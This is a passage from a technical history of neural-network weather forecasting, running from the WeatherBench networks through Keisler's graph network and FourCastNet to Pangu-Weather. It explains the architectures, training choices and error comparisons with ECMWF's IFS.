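Rasp and Thuerey trained direct networks, one for each lead time, and continuous networks, which receive the lead time as an extra input map. Each training example for a continuous network had a random lead time between 6 and 120 hours. The direct networks were better at three days and the continuous ones at five. Rasp and Thuerey suspect that training on many lead times reduces overfitting, perhaps because the varied lead times act like additional data.

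A network this large could easily memorize 37 years of weather. To prevent this, Rasp and Thuerey first trained it on 150 years of output from a German climate model, then on ERA5 with parameter adjustments a hundred times smaller than in ordinary training. This pretraining reduced the direct network's three-day error from 314 to 268 and the continuous network's five-day error from 545 to 499.

They also tested networks trained only on simulated weather. On the real weather of 2017 and 2018, the direct network trained this way had Z500 errors of 323 and 561, against 314 and 561 for the one trained only on ERA5. At this coarse scale, the simulated atmosphere is evidently similar enough to the real one for a network to learn nearly as much about Z500 from it. Pretraining did not improve rainfall forecasts.

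To see what the network relied on, Rasp and Thuerey calculated how much a small change at each point of the input map would alter the forecast temperature over London. On average, the influential area lay to the west and stretched farther west at longer lead times, as a meteorologist would expect. But in at least one three-day forecast it extended as far as Hawaii, even though a disturbance in physical models takes five or six days just to cross the Atlantic. The network had probably learned coincidences in its training data.

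They also tried a rollout, but its errors compounded. Training over two steps, as Weyn and colleagues had done, would have taken too much computing time with such a large network. Their model was more accurate than the cubed-sphere model, but without a working rollout it couldn't forecast beyond five days, and it produced only the four fields that WeatherBench scores.

### The best network of 2021 against the IFS

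Rasp and Thuerey's model still had the best WeatherBench scores in 2021, when their paper appeared in a journal. *WeatherBench Probability* (Garg, Rasp and Thuerey, 2022) gives Z500 errors of 375 and 627 for another 2021 network, by Clare and colleagues. The table compares the main networks with the IFS on the same test years and coarse grid.

| Model | Z500, 3 days (m²/s²) | Z500, 5 days (m²/s²) | 850 hPa temperature, 5 days (°C) | 2 m temperature, 5 days (°C) |
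|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherBench CNN, direct | 626 | 757 | 3.37 | – |
| Weyn and colleagues, cubed sphere | 373 | 611 | 2.87 | – |
| Rasp and Thuerey, direct | 268 | 523 | 2.52 | 2.03 |
| Rasp and Thuerey, continuous | 284 | 499 | 2.41 | 1.92 |
| IFS, T63 | 268 | 463 | 2.52 | 2.44 |
| Operational IFS | 154 | 334 | 2.03 | 1.77 |

For Z500, the best network matched T63 at three days and was slightly worse at five. Its error was 74% larger than that of the operational IFS at three days and 49% larger at five. The network's three-day forecast was about as good as an IFS forecast for a little over four days ahead, and its five-day forecast was about as good as an IFS forecast for nearly seven. These are rough figures, based on the assumption that the IFS error grows by the same amount each day. At the historical pace of one day of improvement per decade, the network was roughly one to two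 decades behind the IFS.

The network came much closer to the IFS on temperature at 2 m, with an error of 1.92 °C against 1.77 °C. But the comparison favors the network, because training on ERA5 automatically corrects for systematic differences between a forecast and ERA5, while the IFS scores come from raw output without the statistical correction that forecasters normally apply. On such a coarse grid, those differences matter most near the ground.

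RMSE also does not show how smooth the network's maps had become. In one sample forecast from Rasp and Thuerey, the five-day rainfall map contains no extreme events.

The ensemble mean, a harder baseline to beat, had Z500 errors of 145 at three days and 297 at five days in tests by Garg and colleagues. The network's five-day error was 68% higher. Garg and colleagues also trained networks of the same type, without pretraining, to forecast probabilities three days ahead. Their best Z500 result on a standard score for such forecasts, where lower is better, was 143, against 66 for the ECMWF ensemble. Chantry and colleagues recall that ECMWF thought operational use was unlikely and the approach a poor use of its resources, because the networks were no better than an IFS with a 200 km grid.

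## Keisler's graph network and FourCastNet, February 2022

Two preprints of February 2022 brought neural networks much closer to the scale of a working forecast model. Keisler (2022), in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, predicted 78 atmospheric fields on a 1-degree grid. Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *FourCastNet*, predicted 20 fields on the full 0.25-degree grid of ERA5. The best earlier networks for real weather had predicted four fields or fewer on grids of about 2 degrees or coarser.

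### Copying the variables of a physical model

Ryan Keisler, a former cosmologist who had moved into industry, built his model in the second half of 2021. He reasoned that physical models work very well, so a network should use the same variables as they do, on as dense a grid as the computer's memory allows. He chose temperature, geopotential height, specific humidity (the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air) and the three components of the wind. The model represents each variable at 13 pressure levels from 1,000 to 50 hPa, which makes 78 values at each of 65,160 grid points, or about 5 million numbers per time step. By his count, that is 50 to 2,000 times as many as the best earlier networks predicted.

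A denser state should simplify the network's task. A network that receives only Z500 has to infer the winds and temperatures that will change it. Keisler argues that a network with a grid as fine and time steps as short as those of a physical model would "only" have to learn the laws of physics, which are fairly compact.

The network also receives the incoming sunlight, the height of the ground, a map of land and sea, the day of the year and the position of each point. It starts from a single state of the atmosphere, according to both Keisler's paper and workshop slides, though Rasp and colleagues describe it as taking two states six hours apart. It does not predict any surface variables, such as rain or temperature at 2 m.

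### Graph networks: encode, process, decode

A graph, in this sense, is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, called edges. Each node holds a list of numbers, and so does each edge, for example the distance and direction from one node to the other. A graph neural network updates these numbers by message passing, which Alexe (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks*, an ECMWF lecture, breaks into an update of the edges followed by an update of the nodes. In a common form,

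$$m_{j\to i} = \phi_e\,(h_i,\,h_j,\,e_{ij}), \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i + \phi_v\Bigl(h_i,\ \sum_{j} m_{j\to i}\Bigr)$$

$h_i$ and $h_j$ are the numbers at linked nodes $i$ and $j$, $e_{ij}$ are the numbers on the edge between them, and $m_{j\to i}$ is the message from $j$ to $i$. The functions $\phi_e$ and $\phi_v$ are small neural networks with parameters learned in training. Every edge uses the same $\phi_e$, and every node uses the same $\phi_v$.

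Suppose $\phi_e$ has learned to multiply the height difference between two nodes by the eastward distance between them, in grid cells. A node at 5,500 m has one neighbour at 5,520 m, one cell to the west, and another at 5,480 m, one cell to the east. Each sends a message of −20, and the sum, −40, is the change in height over the two cells. A convolutional filter can compute the same slope, but only if every point has its neighbours in the same relative positions. A graph network uses the relative position to compute each message and can sum messages from any number of neighbours, so the nodes can lie anywhere on a sphere and the poles need no special treatment.

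Keisler took his overall design from Tobias Pfaff and colleagues, who had used graph networks to simulate other physical systems. The design has three parts, each a separate graph network.

The encoder moves the data from the latitude-longitude grid to 5,882 nodes spread almost evenly over the globe, about 330 km apart. These nodes come from subdividing an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. Each node gathers information from the grid points around it, about 11 on average and many more near the poles, where the original grid is needlessly dense. The encoder then produces 256 numbers per node, which no longer correspond to named quantities such as temperature.

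The processor then runs nine rounds of message passing among these nodes. In each round, a node exchanges information with its immediate neighbours, so after nine rounds it has information from up to about 3,000 km away. This is ample for one six-hour step, in which a 50 m/s jet stream carries air only about 1,100 km.

Finally, the decoder returns to the latitude-longitude grid. For each grid point, it combines the results from nearby nodes with the point's original 78 values to compute how much each value will change over the next six hours. The original values matter because the processor works with only about 1.5 million numbers, less than a third of what the full grid holds, and the encoding loses some fine detail. Adding the changes to the current state gives the new state, which the model uses to predict the following six hours.

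### Training over twelve steps

The network has 6.7 million parameters, about as many as the network Rasp and Thuerey trained in 2020. Keisler trained it on ERA5 states at three-hour intervals from 1979 to 2020, leaving out three years for validation and three for testing.

Weyn, Durran and Caruana had already stabilized their cubed-sphere model by training it over two successive passes that together covered 24 hours of forecast. Keisler, who credits them with the idea, used longer rollouts. He trained in three rounds, with rollouts of 4, 8 and then 12 steps, the longest covering three days, and added up the error at every step. Adjusting the parameters normally requires keeping the intermediate results of every step in memory. Keisler's program discarded many of them and recomputed them when needed, which saved memory but took more time. The longer rollouts may not have been essential, since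 a version trained on four steps throughout did only slightly worse.

How Keisler scaled the errors in the loss mattered more. The loss adds up errors in metres, degrees and metres per second, so they need a common scale. Keisler divided each error by the typical change in that variable over three hours, which worked significantly better than the more obvious choice of dividing by its overall variation. The network predicts changes, so this scale measures each error relative to what the network has to predict.

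Keisler tuned the model with many small experiments and did not test each choice separately, so it is unclear from his paper how much the graph design contributed. In an early experiment, gathering data over an area of equal size everywhere on the globe worked better than a three-by-three filter, but he calls this mild evidence. Training first on 2-degree data improved the final 1-degree model, for reasons he did not understand. Three-hour steps gave worse forecasts than six-hour steps, which seems to weaken his argument for imitating the short steps of physical models. He suspects that the extra steps gave errors more chances to accumulate.

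Forecasts ran without trouble for about six days. After that, a pattern of hexagons from the icosahedral nodes began to appear. Keisler's project page shows a year-long rollout of 1,460 steps that stayed numerically stable but became far too smooth and kept the hexagon pattern.

### Better than the American model, for the most part

Keisler first compared his network with those of Weyn and colleagues and of Rasp and Thuerey. It had lower errors than both for Z500 and for temperature at 850 hPa, but the test years differed. Keisler tested on 2016 because the WeatherBench test years were 2017, which he had used for validation, and 2018, which was in his training data.

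Keisler's harder test was against two physical models, ECMWF's IFS and the Global Forecast System (GFS) of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. He used both models' official 2020 scores outside the tropics to compare errors in geopotential height, temperature, wind and relative humidity. His network generally beat the GFS version in use that year and generally lost to ECMWF's model, as he writes in the chart's caption. In the abstract and main text he calls the network "comparable" to both, which is a little generous in ECMWF's case. Chantry (2024), in *Data-driven weather forecasts*, an ECMWF lecture, describes the network as competitive with the GFS, which seems fairer.

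Keisler made an unusual correction to his model's scores. He started his forecasts from ERA5, which uses observations made up to several hours after the nominal start time. To offset this, he moved the model's error curve six hours earlier, so the error of a 120-hour forecast counts as the error at 114 hours. He also smoothed his maps slightly to match the coarse scale on which weather centres score their forecasts.

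Humidity was the exception to ECMWF's lead. According to Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, Keisler claimed to forecast specific humidity more accurately than the IFS after day 3, but Keisler's chart shows relative humidity, which also depends on temperature. Both fields are patchy, and smooth forecasts tend to get a low RMSE on patchy fields, so this result is weaker evidence of skill than a lower RMSE on Z500 would have been.

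Keisler also connected a version of the model to live GFS output. He trained this version on 712 GFS forecasts from 2021, so it learned to imitate the GFS and could not be expected to improve on it. On 25 January 2022, the model took GFS maps as they came out and extended them by three days. It closely approximated how the new GFS forecast would differ from the previous one, 22 minutes before the GFS published that part of the forecast. A five-day forecast took 0.8 seconds on one graphics processor, and training used about $370 of rented computing time. A team at Google DeepMind later built GraphCast by scaling the same design up to 0.25 degrees.

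### FourCastNet's Fourier layers

Nvidia, the maker of graphics processors, developed FourCastNet (short for Fourier ForeCasting Neural Network) with the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and four universities. Pathak and colleagues wanted to forecast surface wind and rain, which vary over short distances, so they used a fine grid of 720 by 1,440 points, about 500 times as many points as the coarsest WeatherBench grid.

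Pathak and colleagues started from the vision transformer, an image network that cuts a picture into square patches and lets every patch influence every other. It normally does this through self-attention, which compares all pairs of patches, so doubling the number of patches quadruples the computation. FourCastNet's patches are 8 by 8 grid points, which makes 90 by 180, or 16,200 patches, and about 262 million pairs. To avoid comparing every pair, the team used an adaptive Fourier neural operator, which mixes information between patches by representing it as a combination of waves.

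FourCastNet first condenses each patch into 768 numbers, called channels. A patch contains 64 points with 20 variables each, 1,280 values in all, and each channel is a learned weighted sum of those values. Another set of learned numbers encodes the patch's position on the map.

Each layer then begins with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the map of each channel as a sum of waves of different lengths and directions:

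$$z_{m,n} = [\mathrm{DFT}(X)]_{m,n}$$

where $X$ holds the patches and $z_{m,n}$ gives the strength and position of one wave in all 768 channels. Every wave depends on every patch, and so any change to a wave alters the whole map. Take four patches in a ring, with values 6, 2, 0 and 4. They consist of an average of 3 and a single wave, +3, −1, −3, +1. Halving that wave changes all four patches at once, to 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 3.5.

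Next, a small two-layer network, written MLP, mixes the channels of each wave:

$$\tilde z_{m,n} = S_\lambda\bigl(\mathrm{MLP}(z_{m,n})\bigr), \qquad S_\lambda(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max(|x|-\lambda,\,0)$$

The network mixes the channels in eight separate groups of 96 to reduce computation. The function $S_\lambda$ sets values smaller than $\lambda$, here 0.01, to zero and shrinks the rest by that amount, which removes the faintest waves. The same small network handles all the waves, so it must be non-linear to pass information between patches. If it only multiplied every wave by the same weights, transforming back would give the same result as multiplying each patch by those weights. The non-linearity lets it treat strong and weak waves differently.

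The last step transforms the waves back into patches and adds the layer's original input:

$$y_{m,n} = [\mathrm{IDFT}(\tilde z)]_{m,n} + X_{m,n}$$

Another small network then mixes the channels within each patch. FourCastNet has twelve such layers, and a final weighted sum turns each patch back into 64 grid points with 20 variables each.

The saving comes from the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm whose work grows with $N\log N$ for $N$ patches instead of $N^2$. For 16,200 patches, $N\log_2 N$ is about 226,000, less than a thousandth of the number of pairs. These figures ignore constant factors, but Pathak and colleagues also measured memory use and found that training on one example at a time takes about 10 GB at 0.25 degrees. By their estimate, Rasp and Thuerey's convolutional network would need 83 GB on the same grid, and it would still need more layers to carry information as far across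 the globe.

A two-dimensional Fourier transform treats opposite edges of the map as joined, which is correct for east and west but wrongly makes the north and south poles neighbours. Nvidia's 2023 successor replaced the flat waves with spherical harmonics, the equivalent waves on a sphere, and Chantry credits the newer model with better stability.

### Twenty variables and two training steps

Most of FourCastNet's 20 variables describe the lower atmosphere. Five are at or near the surface: two wind components at 10 m, temperature at 2 m, surface pressure and sea-level pressure. The rest are geopotential at four pressure levels, wind at three of them, temperature and relative humidity at two, and the total water vapour in the column of air. A second network of the same type estimates rain from the first network's output. Pathak and colleagues kept rain separate because it is zero in most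 places and has little effect on how the other variables develop.

| | Keisler | FourCastNet |
|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | 1 degree | 0.25 degrees |
| Values per grid point | 78 | 20, plus rain |
| Pressure levels | 13 | 4 |
| Numbers per time step | 5 million | 21 million |
| Time step | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Longest rollout in training | 12 steps (3 days) | 2 steps (12 hours) |

Pathak and colleagues trained FourCastNet on ERA5 states six hours apart from 1979 to 2015. They first trained it to predict a single step, then fine-tuned it on two steps by feeding the first prediction back in and adding the two errors.

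Two steps reveal little about how errors grow. In the simple error model used above for the first WeatherBench network, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$ and adds a new one. The error with $a = 1.2$ is only 10% larger than with $a = 1$ after two steps, but 3.3 times as large after Keisler's twelve, so the twelve-step loss penalizes error growth far more heavily. In *Pangu-Weather*, the preprint on Huawei's rival model, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) judged that FourCastNet's fine-tuning had brought only a limited gain.

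### Forty-five thousand times faster

FourCastNet produces a week-long forecast in less than two seconds. Pathak and colleagues estimated that it is about 45,000 times as fast as the IFS, based on published timings of ECMWF's ensemble. The ensemble took 82 minutes on 1,530 computing nodes to run 51 forecasts of 15 days on an 18 km grid, which is equivalent to 984,000 node-seconds for 100 forecasts of one day. For those 100 forecasts, FourCastNet needed 7 node-seconds on its own grid and would need an estimated 22 on an 18 km grid.

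The two kinds of node differ greatly because FourCastNet's had four graphics processors and the IFS's had none. The IFS also computes many more variables, on many more levels. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge these differences and present the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The gap would still be enormous after a generous allowance for the hardware. In a follow-up that August, also titled *FourCastNet*, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) reported an 80,000-fold speedup in producing a forecast, and described the accuracy more modestly as "approaching" the state of the art.

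Because FourCastNet is fast, large ensembles take little computing time. Pathak and colleagues ran 100 forecasts from slightly different starting states, which they made by adding random noise to ERA5. The average of the 100 was more accurate than a single FourCastNet run at lead times beyond about 70 hours for surface wind and 100 hours for Z500.

### How close it came to the IFS

The impression that FourCastNet had overtaken the IFS probably goes back to its abstract. There, Pathak and colleagues claim to match the IFS on large-scale variables only in the first days of a forecast, but they set no time limit when they describe the model as "outperforming IFS for small-scale variables" such as rain. The body of the paper is more careful:

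- Up to about 48 hours, FourCastNet beat the IFS on RMSE, ACC or both for rain, wind and temperature.
- Up to about three days, the two were comparable, including on Z500.
- From then until the end of the week, FourCastNet was behind on every variable, though by a margin that Pathak and colleagues call close.

In their section on computing costs they say outright that the IFS is generally more accurate.

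Even FourCastNet's wins at short lead times should be discounted somewhat. As in the original WeatherBench, scoring against ERA5 put the IFS at a disadvantage, because the IFS starts from its own analysis. Rasp and colleagues note that this handicap is largest in the first part of a forecast, which is where FourCastNet came out ahead. The IFS forecasts also came from a public archive of runs on the ensemble's 18 km grid, not from HRES. The Z500 comparison covers only 36 start dates in 2018, compared with about 180 for wind and rain.

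At five days, FourCastNet was clearly less accurate than the IFS. Bi and colleagues put its Z500 error at 484.5 m²/s² for a single run and 462.5 for the 100-member average, against 333.7 for the IFS. FourCastNet's figures are approximate because Pathak and colleagues had published their scores only as curves, but the single run's error is about 45% higher than that of the IFS and the ensemble average's is 39% higher. Comparing an ensemble average with a single IFS run also favours FourCastNet, since the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble had an error of 297 in tests by Garg and colleagues.

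In the older WeatherBench scores, Rasp and Thuerey's best network had a five-day Z500 error of 499 on a grid more than 20 times coarser than FourCastNet's, and the IFS run with a 1.9-degree grid had 463. The grids and test dates differ somewhat, but FourCastNet's Z500 forecasts were evidently only a little better than those of the best network of 2020, and not much closer to ECMWF's accuracy at day 5. Its finer grid did let it forecast surface winds and rain and show hurricanes, which the older network could not do. It also made a whole week's forecast by rollout, a method that had failed for Rasp and Thuerey.

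Bi and colleagues blamed two features of FourCastNet's design. It treats the levels of the atmosphere as channels of a flat map, with no explicit vertical dimension, and it needs 28 steps to reach day 7, each adding to the error.

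## Pangu-Weather: three-dimensional attention and four forecast steps

Six researchers at Huawei Cloud in Shenzhen designed Pangu-Weather to avoid both of these weaknesses. Their network treats height as a third dimension and can forecast a day ahead in a single step. In the preprint of November 2022, they reported lower errors than the IFS for every variable they compared, at every lead time up to a week. No earlier network had achieved this. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature* the following July, repeated the result in more careful words.

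### How attention works

Pangu-Weather is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating text. A transformer works on a set of tokens, each a list of numbers. A token represents a word or part of a word in a language model, and one patch of the picture in a vision transformer, the version for images that FourCastNet also drew on.

A trained convolutional filter always gives the neighbour to the west the same weight, whatever the weather. Attention calculates the weights anew for each input. The network multiplies every token by three learned matrices, which produces three new lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the second influences the first, and the value is what the second contributes. Bi and colleagues give the formula as

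$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{SoftMax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}} + B\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the query and the key are similar. $D$ is the number of entries in a query, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with $D$. $B$ is the positional bias, a learned number added to each score that depends on the two tokens' positions. SoftMax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights for each token are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying by $V$ gives a weighted average of the values.

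Take a patch with one neighbour to the west and one to the east, and suppose that all three tokens get a score of 1 from their content. In the middle latitudes, where weather mostly arrives from the west, the network might have learned a bias of +1 for the western neighbour and −1 for the eastern one. The scores become 1 for the patch itself, 2 for the west and 0 for the east, and SoftMax turns them into weights of 24%, 67% and 9%. In the trade winds, which blow from the east, the opposite biases would give the eastern neighbour the 67%. If the values are 1, 4 and −2, the result is 2.7 in the first case and −0.7 in the second. (All these numbers are invented.)

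### One state on its way through the network

Pangu-Weather represents the atmosphere with five variables at each of 13 pressure levels, from 1,000 to 50 hPa: geopotential, specific humidity, temperature and two wind components. At the surface, it uses sea-level pressure, temperature at 2 m and two wind components at 10 m. This gives 69 values at each of about a million grid points, or 72 million numbers, more than three times as many as in FourCastNet. The network also receives fixed maps of terrain height, land and sea, and soil type. Its weather input comes from a single time, because Bi and colleagues did not have enough computer memory to include more.

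| Stage | Height × longitude × latitude | Numbers at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Input, upper air | 13 × 1,440 × 721 | 5 |
| Input, surface | 1 × 1,440 × 721 | 4 |
| Patches, encoder layers 1–2 | 8 × 360 × 181 | 192 |
| Encoder layers 3–8, decoder layers 1–6 | 8 × 180 × 91 | 384 |
| Decoder layers 7–8 | 8 × 360 × 181 | 192 |
| Output | same as input | 5 and 4 |

The network first cuts the upper air into blocks two pressure levels deep and four by four grid points across. Each block contains 32 points with five variables, or 160 values, which a learned layer converts into a token of 192 numbers. The 13 pressure levels do not divide evenly by two, so the program pads the data with zeros to get seven layers of blocks. Surface patches of four by four points make up an eighth layer. This gives 521,280 tokens, each covering one degree of latitude and longitude, the same as the spacing of Keisler's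 grid.

Comparing every token with every other would take about 272 billion scores per layer. Bi and colleagues therefore calculated attention only within small windows, a method from the Swin transformer, a 2021 image network. Each window contains at most 144 tokens (2 × 12 × 6 in height, longitude and latitude), which cuts the number of scores to about 75 million. Fixed windows would prevent information from passing between neighbouring regions, so every layer shifts them by half their width relative to the layer before. The program joins two half-windows into one at the eastern and western edges of the map, but not at the poles.

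After two layers, the encoder merges each group of four horizontally adjacent tokens into one. The same window now covers 24 degrees of longitude and 12 of latitude, and the data pass through six encoder layers and six decoder layers at this coarser spacing. These dimensions imply that the twelve layers can carry information roughly 7,000 km north or south. A jet stream of 50 m/s carries air about 4,300 km in a day, so that is far enough even for a 24-hour step. The decoder then returns to the finer spacing, using a shortcut from the encoder like those in Weyn and colleagues' U-Net, and a final learned layer expands each token back into grid-point values.

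### A bias for each latitude and height

The original Swin transformer uses a relative bias, which depends only on the distance and direction between two tokens and is therefore the same across the whole image. This suits photographs, where an object can appear anywhere. Bi and colleagues give two reasons why it suits the atmosphere less well. The same offset in longitude covers less ground near the poles than at the equator. Weather also depends on absolute position, since geopotential varies strongly with latitude, and typical winds and temperatures vary with height.

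Pangu-Weather learns a separate table of biases for each window position in latitude and height. All longitudes share the same tables, because the spacing along a line of latitude is constant and the line closes on itself. This "Earth-specific" bias lets the network treat the two hemispheres differently, which early convolutional networks could do only with extra inputs or separate filters.

The change increases the number of bias parameters by a factor of 527. They account for 40.4 million of the network's 64.2 million parameters, according to *Architectural insights into and training methodology optimization of Pangu-Weather* (To, Quinting and colleagues, 2024). Looking up a bias takes no more arithmetic than before, and Bi and colleagues found that the network learned faster with the new tables.

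### Four networks and a greedy rule

Bi and colleagues trained four networks of this design, which predict the weather 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Together they have about 256 million parameters. The loss is the mean absolute error, which gives large errors less weight than a squared error does. The team also weighted the variables so that each would contribute a similar amount to the loss, with a weight of 3.0 for geopotential and 0.6 for specific humidity.

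To forecast for a given hour, the program always uses the longest step that still fits into the remaining time. Bi and colleagues call this scheme hierarchical temporal aggregation. For a lead time of $T$ hours, the number of calls to a network is

$$N(T) = \left\lfloor\frac{T}{24}\right\rfloor + \left\lfloor\frac{T \bmod 24}{6}\right\rfloor + \left\lfloor\frac{T \bmod 6}{3}\right\rfloor + (T \bmod 3)$$

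where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Lead time | Steps in hours | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 23 hours | 6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1 | 6 |
| 56 hours | 24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1 | 5 |
| 71 hours | 24 + 24 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1 | 8 |
| 72 hours | 24 + 24 + 24 | 3 |
| 7 days | seven steps of 24 | 7 |

FourCastNet needs 28 calls for a seven-day forecast. Each of Pangu-Weather's steps is a multiple of the next shorter one, so this greedy rule always finds the smallest number of calls. A forecast for any hour in the first week takes at most 12 calls.

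Fewer calls help only if the longer step is accurate enough. In the simple error model used earlier for the WeatherBench network, each six-hour call adds an error $\varepsilon_6$ and multiplies the existing error by $a$. If errors grow equally fast over a day with either network, a single 24-hour call with error $\varepsilon_{24}$ does better than four six-hour calls when

$$\varepsilon_{24} < \varepsilon_6\,(1 + a + a^2 + a^3)$$

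With $a = 1.2$, the 24-hour network is more accurate if its error after one call is less than 5.4 times that of the six-hour network. It probably also has less to learn. The sun is in nearly the same place a day later, so the network does not have to predict the daily rise and fall of temperature, and Pangu-Weather receives no information about the time of day.

In the preprint, Bi and colleagues tested this directly by running each of the four networks on its own for seven days from starting dates in March 2018. Accuracy fell dramatically with the one-hour network, which needed 168 calls, and quickly with the six-hour one. The 24-hour network lost far less. This is good evidence that long steps help when networks are trained only on single predictions, as all four were. It doesn't show that a 24-hour network is better than a six-hour network trained over a long rollout, such as Keisler's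 twelve steps, because Bi and colleagues didn't train one that way.

Bi and colleagues did not train the network over successive calls because training over two calls takes about twice the memory, which would have forced them to use a smaller network. They also expected such training to be less stable. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, adds that longer training rollouts typically make forecasts blurrier. Bi and colleagues made 24 hours their longest forecast step because longer steps are harder to learn, and their design had trouble with very long ones such as 28 days.

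Later work supports the view that short steps are difficult. *Community Research Earth Digital Intelligence Twin (CREDIT)* (2024) describes an hourly network that was less accurate than six-hourly ones and produced spurious short waves. One likely difficulty is that ERA5 assimilates data in 12-hour windows. The analysis can jump slightly where one window ends and the next begins, and an hourly network has to predict these jumps even though they have nothing to do with the weather. *FlowCast-ODE* (2025) reports that errors in another hourly model grow faster around 09:00–10:00 and 21:00–22:00 UTC, when the jumps occur.

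### Uneven accuracy from hour to hour

Under the greedy rule, a 72-hour forecast takes three calls and a 71-hour forecast takes eight, so the forecast for the earlier hour can be worse. The preprint's hourly charts show this clearly for specific humidity at 500 hPa and temperature at 2 m. Bi and colleagues point out that an easy remedy is to run a 72-hour forecast from the state one hour earlier, but they published the uncorrected scores to show the problem.

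Successive maps may also be inconsistent with each other. The forecast for hour 48 comes from two 24-hour calls. The forecast for hour 47 uses the first of these calls and then six shorter ones, so the program never computes hour 48 from hour 47. A front or a storm could jump between the two maps in a way that no real one would. Bonavita warns of such discontinuities, and the *Nature* paper by Bi and colleagues lists temporal inconsistency among the system's limitations. A rollout with a fixed step avoids the problem but is somewhat less accurate.

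Users therefore have to choose a forecast step. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues ran only the 24-hour network for their evaluation at ECMWF. It gives one map per day, which is of little use for a heat wave because the afternoon maximum matters. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025), a study of heat waves in the United States, used the six-hour network so that Pangu-Weather's output would match that of the other models. It also reports a "see-saw" in Pangu-Weather's errors, which swing widely within a single day.

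### The reported scores

Bi and colleagues trained the networks on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, used 2019 for validation and compared the 2018 forecasts with those of the IFS. They started Pangu-Weather's forecasts from ERA5, scored both systems against ERA5 and took the upper-air IFS forecasts from a public archive. The table gives the main RMSE values from the preprint.

| Variable | IFS, 3 days | Pangu-Weather, 3 days | IFS, 5 days | Pangu-Weather, 5 days |
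|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z500 (m²/s²) | 152.8 | 134.5 | 333.7 | 296.7 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa (°C) | 1.37 | 1.14 | 2.06 | 1.79 |
| Temperature at 2 m (°C) | 1.34 | 1.05 | 1.75 | 1.53 |
| Eastward wind at 10 m (m/s) | 1.94 | 1.61 | 2.90 | 2.53 |

At five days, Pangu-Weather's Z500 error was about 30 m, 11% lower than the IFS's 34 m. The other three errors were about 13% lower. Pangu-Weather also beat FourCastNet by a wide margin, including the average of 100 of its runs. Its five-day Z500 error was almost the same as what Garg and colleagues had found for the mean of ECMWF's ensemble, though their tests used a coarser grid and different dates.

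Bi and colleagues also expressed the advantage as a "forecast time gain", the difference between the lead times at which two systems are equally accurate. In the *Nature* version, the gain over the IFS is typically 10 to 15 hours, or four to six years of progress at the historical pace of one day per decade. For specific humidity the gain exceeds 24 hours, though smoothness may account for part of it, as with Keisler's humidity scores. Pangu-Weather beat the IFS in every month for which the preprint gives scores, and by a larger margin in months when both systems did badly, such as April and May.

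A one-day forecast took 1.4 seconds on one graphics processor. Adjusted for differences in processors, this is roughly half as fast as FourCastNet and more than 10,000 times as fast as the IFS. The team used this speed to run 100 forecasts from slightly altered starting states. Averaging them reduced the seven-day Z500 error from 500.3 to 450.6, but made one-day forecasts slightly worse.

These results come from forecasts that started from a reanalysis. When Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started the model from ECMWF's operational analysis instead, its forecasts were about as accurate as those of HRES beyond day 3.

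### From the preprint to *Nature*

The main result of 296.7 against 333.7 is the same in both versions, but the claims around it changed. In the preprint, the team said they had ended "the debate" on whether such methods can surpass NWP, and claimed better accuracy for "all factors". The evidence did not fully support these claims. The team had been unable to download some of the IFS surface forecasts, so they took some scores from WeatherBench and read others off the charts in the FourCastNet paper. They had no IFS scores for sea-level pressure, and argued that Pangu-Weather was probably better there because it was better on other surface variables.

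The *Nature* version claims better results "on reanalysis data" for all tested variables and omits the preprint's sentence about ending the debate. The preprint gave the gain in lead time as more than 12 hours for all variables, but a few lines later as 10 to 15 hours for Z500 and 850 hPa temperature. The journal version gives only 10 to 15 hours, as the typical gain. It also adds scores for 2020 and 2021 and a list of limitations, including the dependence on reanalysis data, the lack of rainfall and the smoothness of the forecasts. The preprint mentioned replacing conventional NWP, but in *Nature* the researchers expect people to combine the two methods.

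### How much the third dimension contributed

Bi and colleagues attribute Pangu-Weather's gain over FourCastNet mainly to its three-dimensional design and longer time steps. They tested the time steps. They also state in both versions of the paper that their experiments showed a significant gain over two-dimensional networks, but they published no comparison in which only the third dimension differed. Comparing Pangu-Weather with FourCastNet does not isolate that effect, because FourCastNet also has far fewer variables and pressure levels and does not use windowed attention.

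In 2024, To and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology ran the missing experiment. They first rebuilt the full 24-hour network and trained it on six-hourly data. Over five days, it beat the IFS on 850 hPa temperature, 2 m temperature and 10 m wind, but not on Z500, and it was less accurate than the original. Because training took so much computing, they made their comparisons on a smaller version that used patches of 2 × 8 × 8 points and 11 years of data. Bi and colleagues had also released small versions of this kind, and the better one had a five-day Z500 error of 338.2, slightly worse than the IFS.

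In the two-dimensional variant, To and colleagues treated the pressure levels as channels, as FourCastNet does, and lengthened each token from 192 to 288 numbers to compensate. This variant reached its lowest loss on the validation year, 0.148, after 263 passes through the data, while the three-dimensional version reached 0.143 after 360. The two-dimensional variant also trained more reliably when they changed the number of examples per parameter update. Replacing the Earth-specific bias in the three-dimensional version with the ordinary relative one left the loss at 0.143 and removed nearly half of the parameters.

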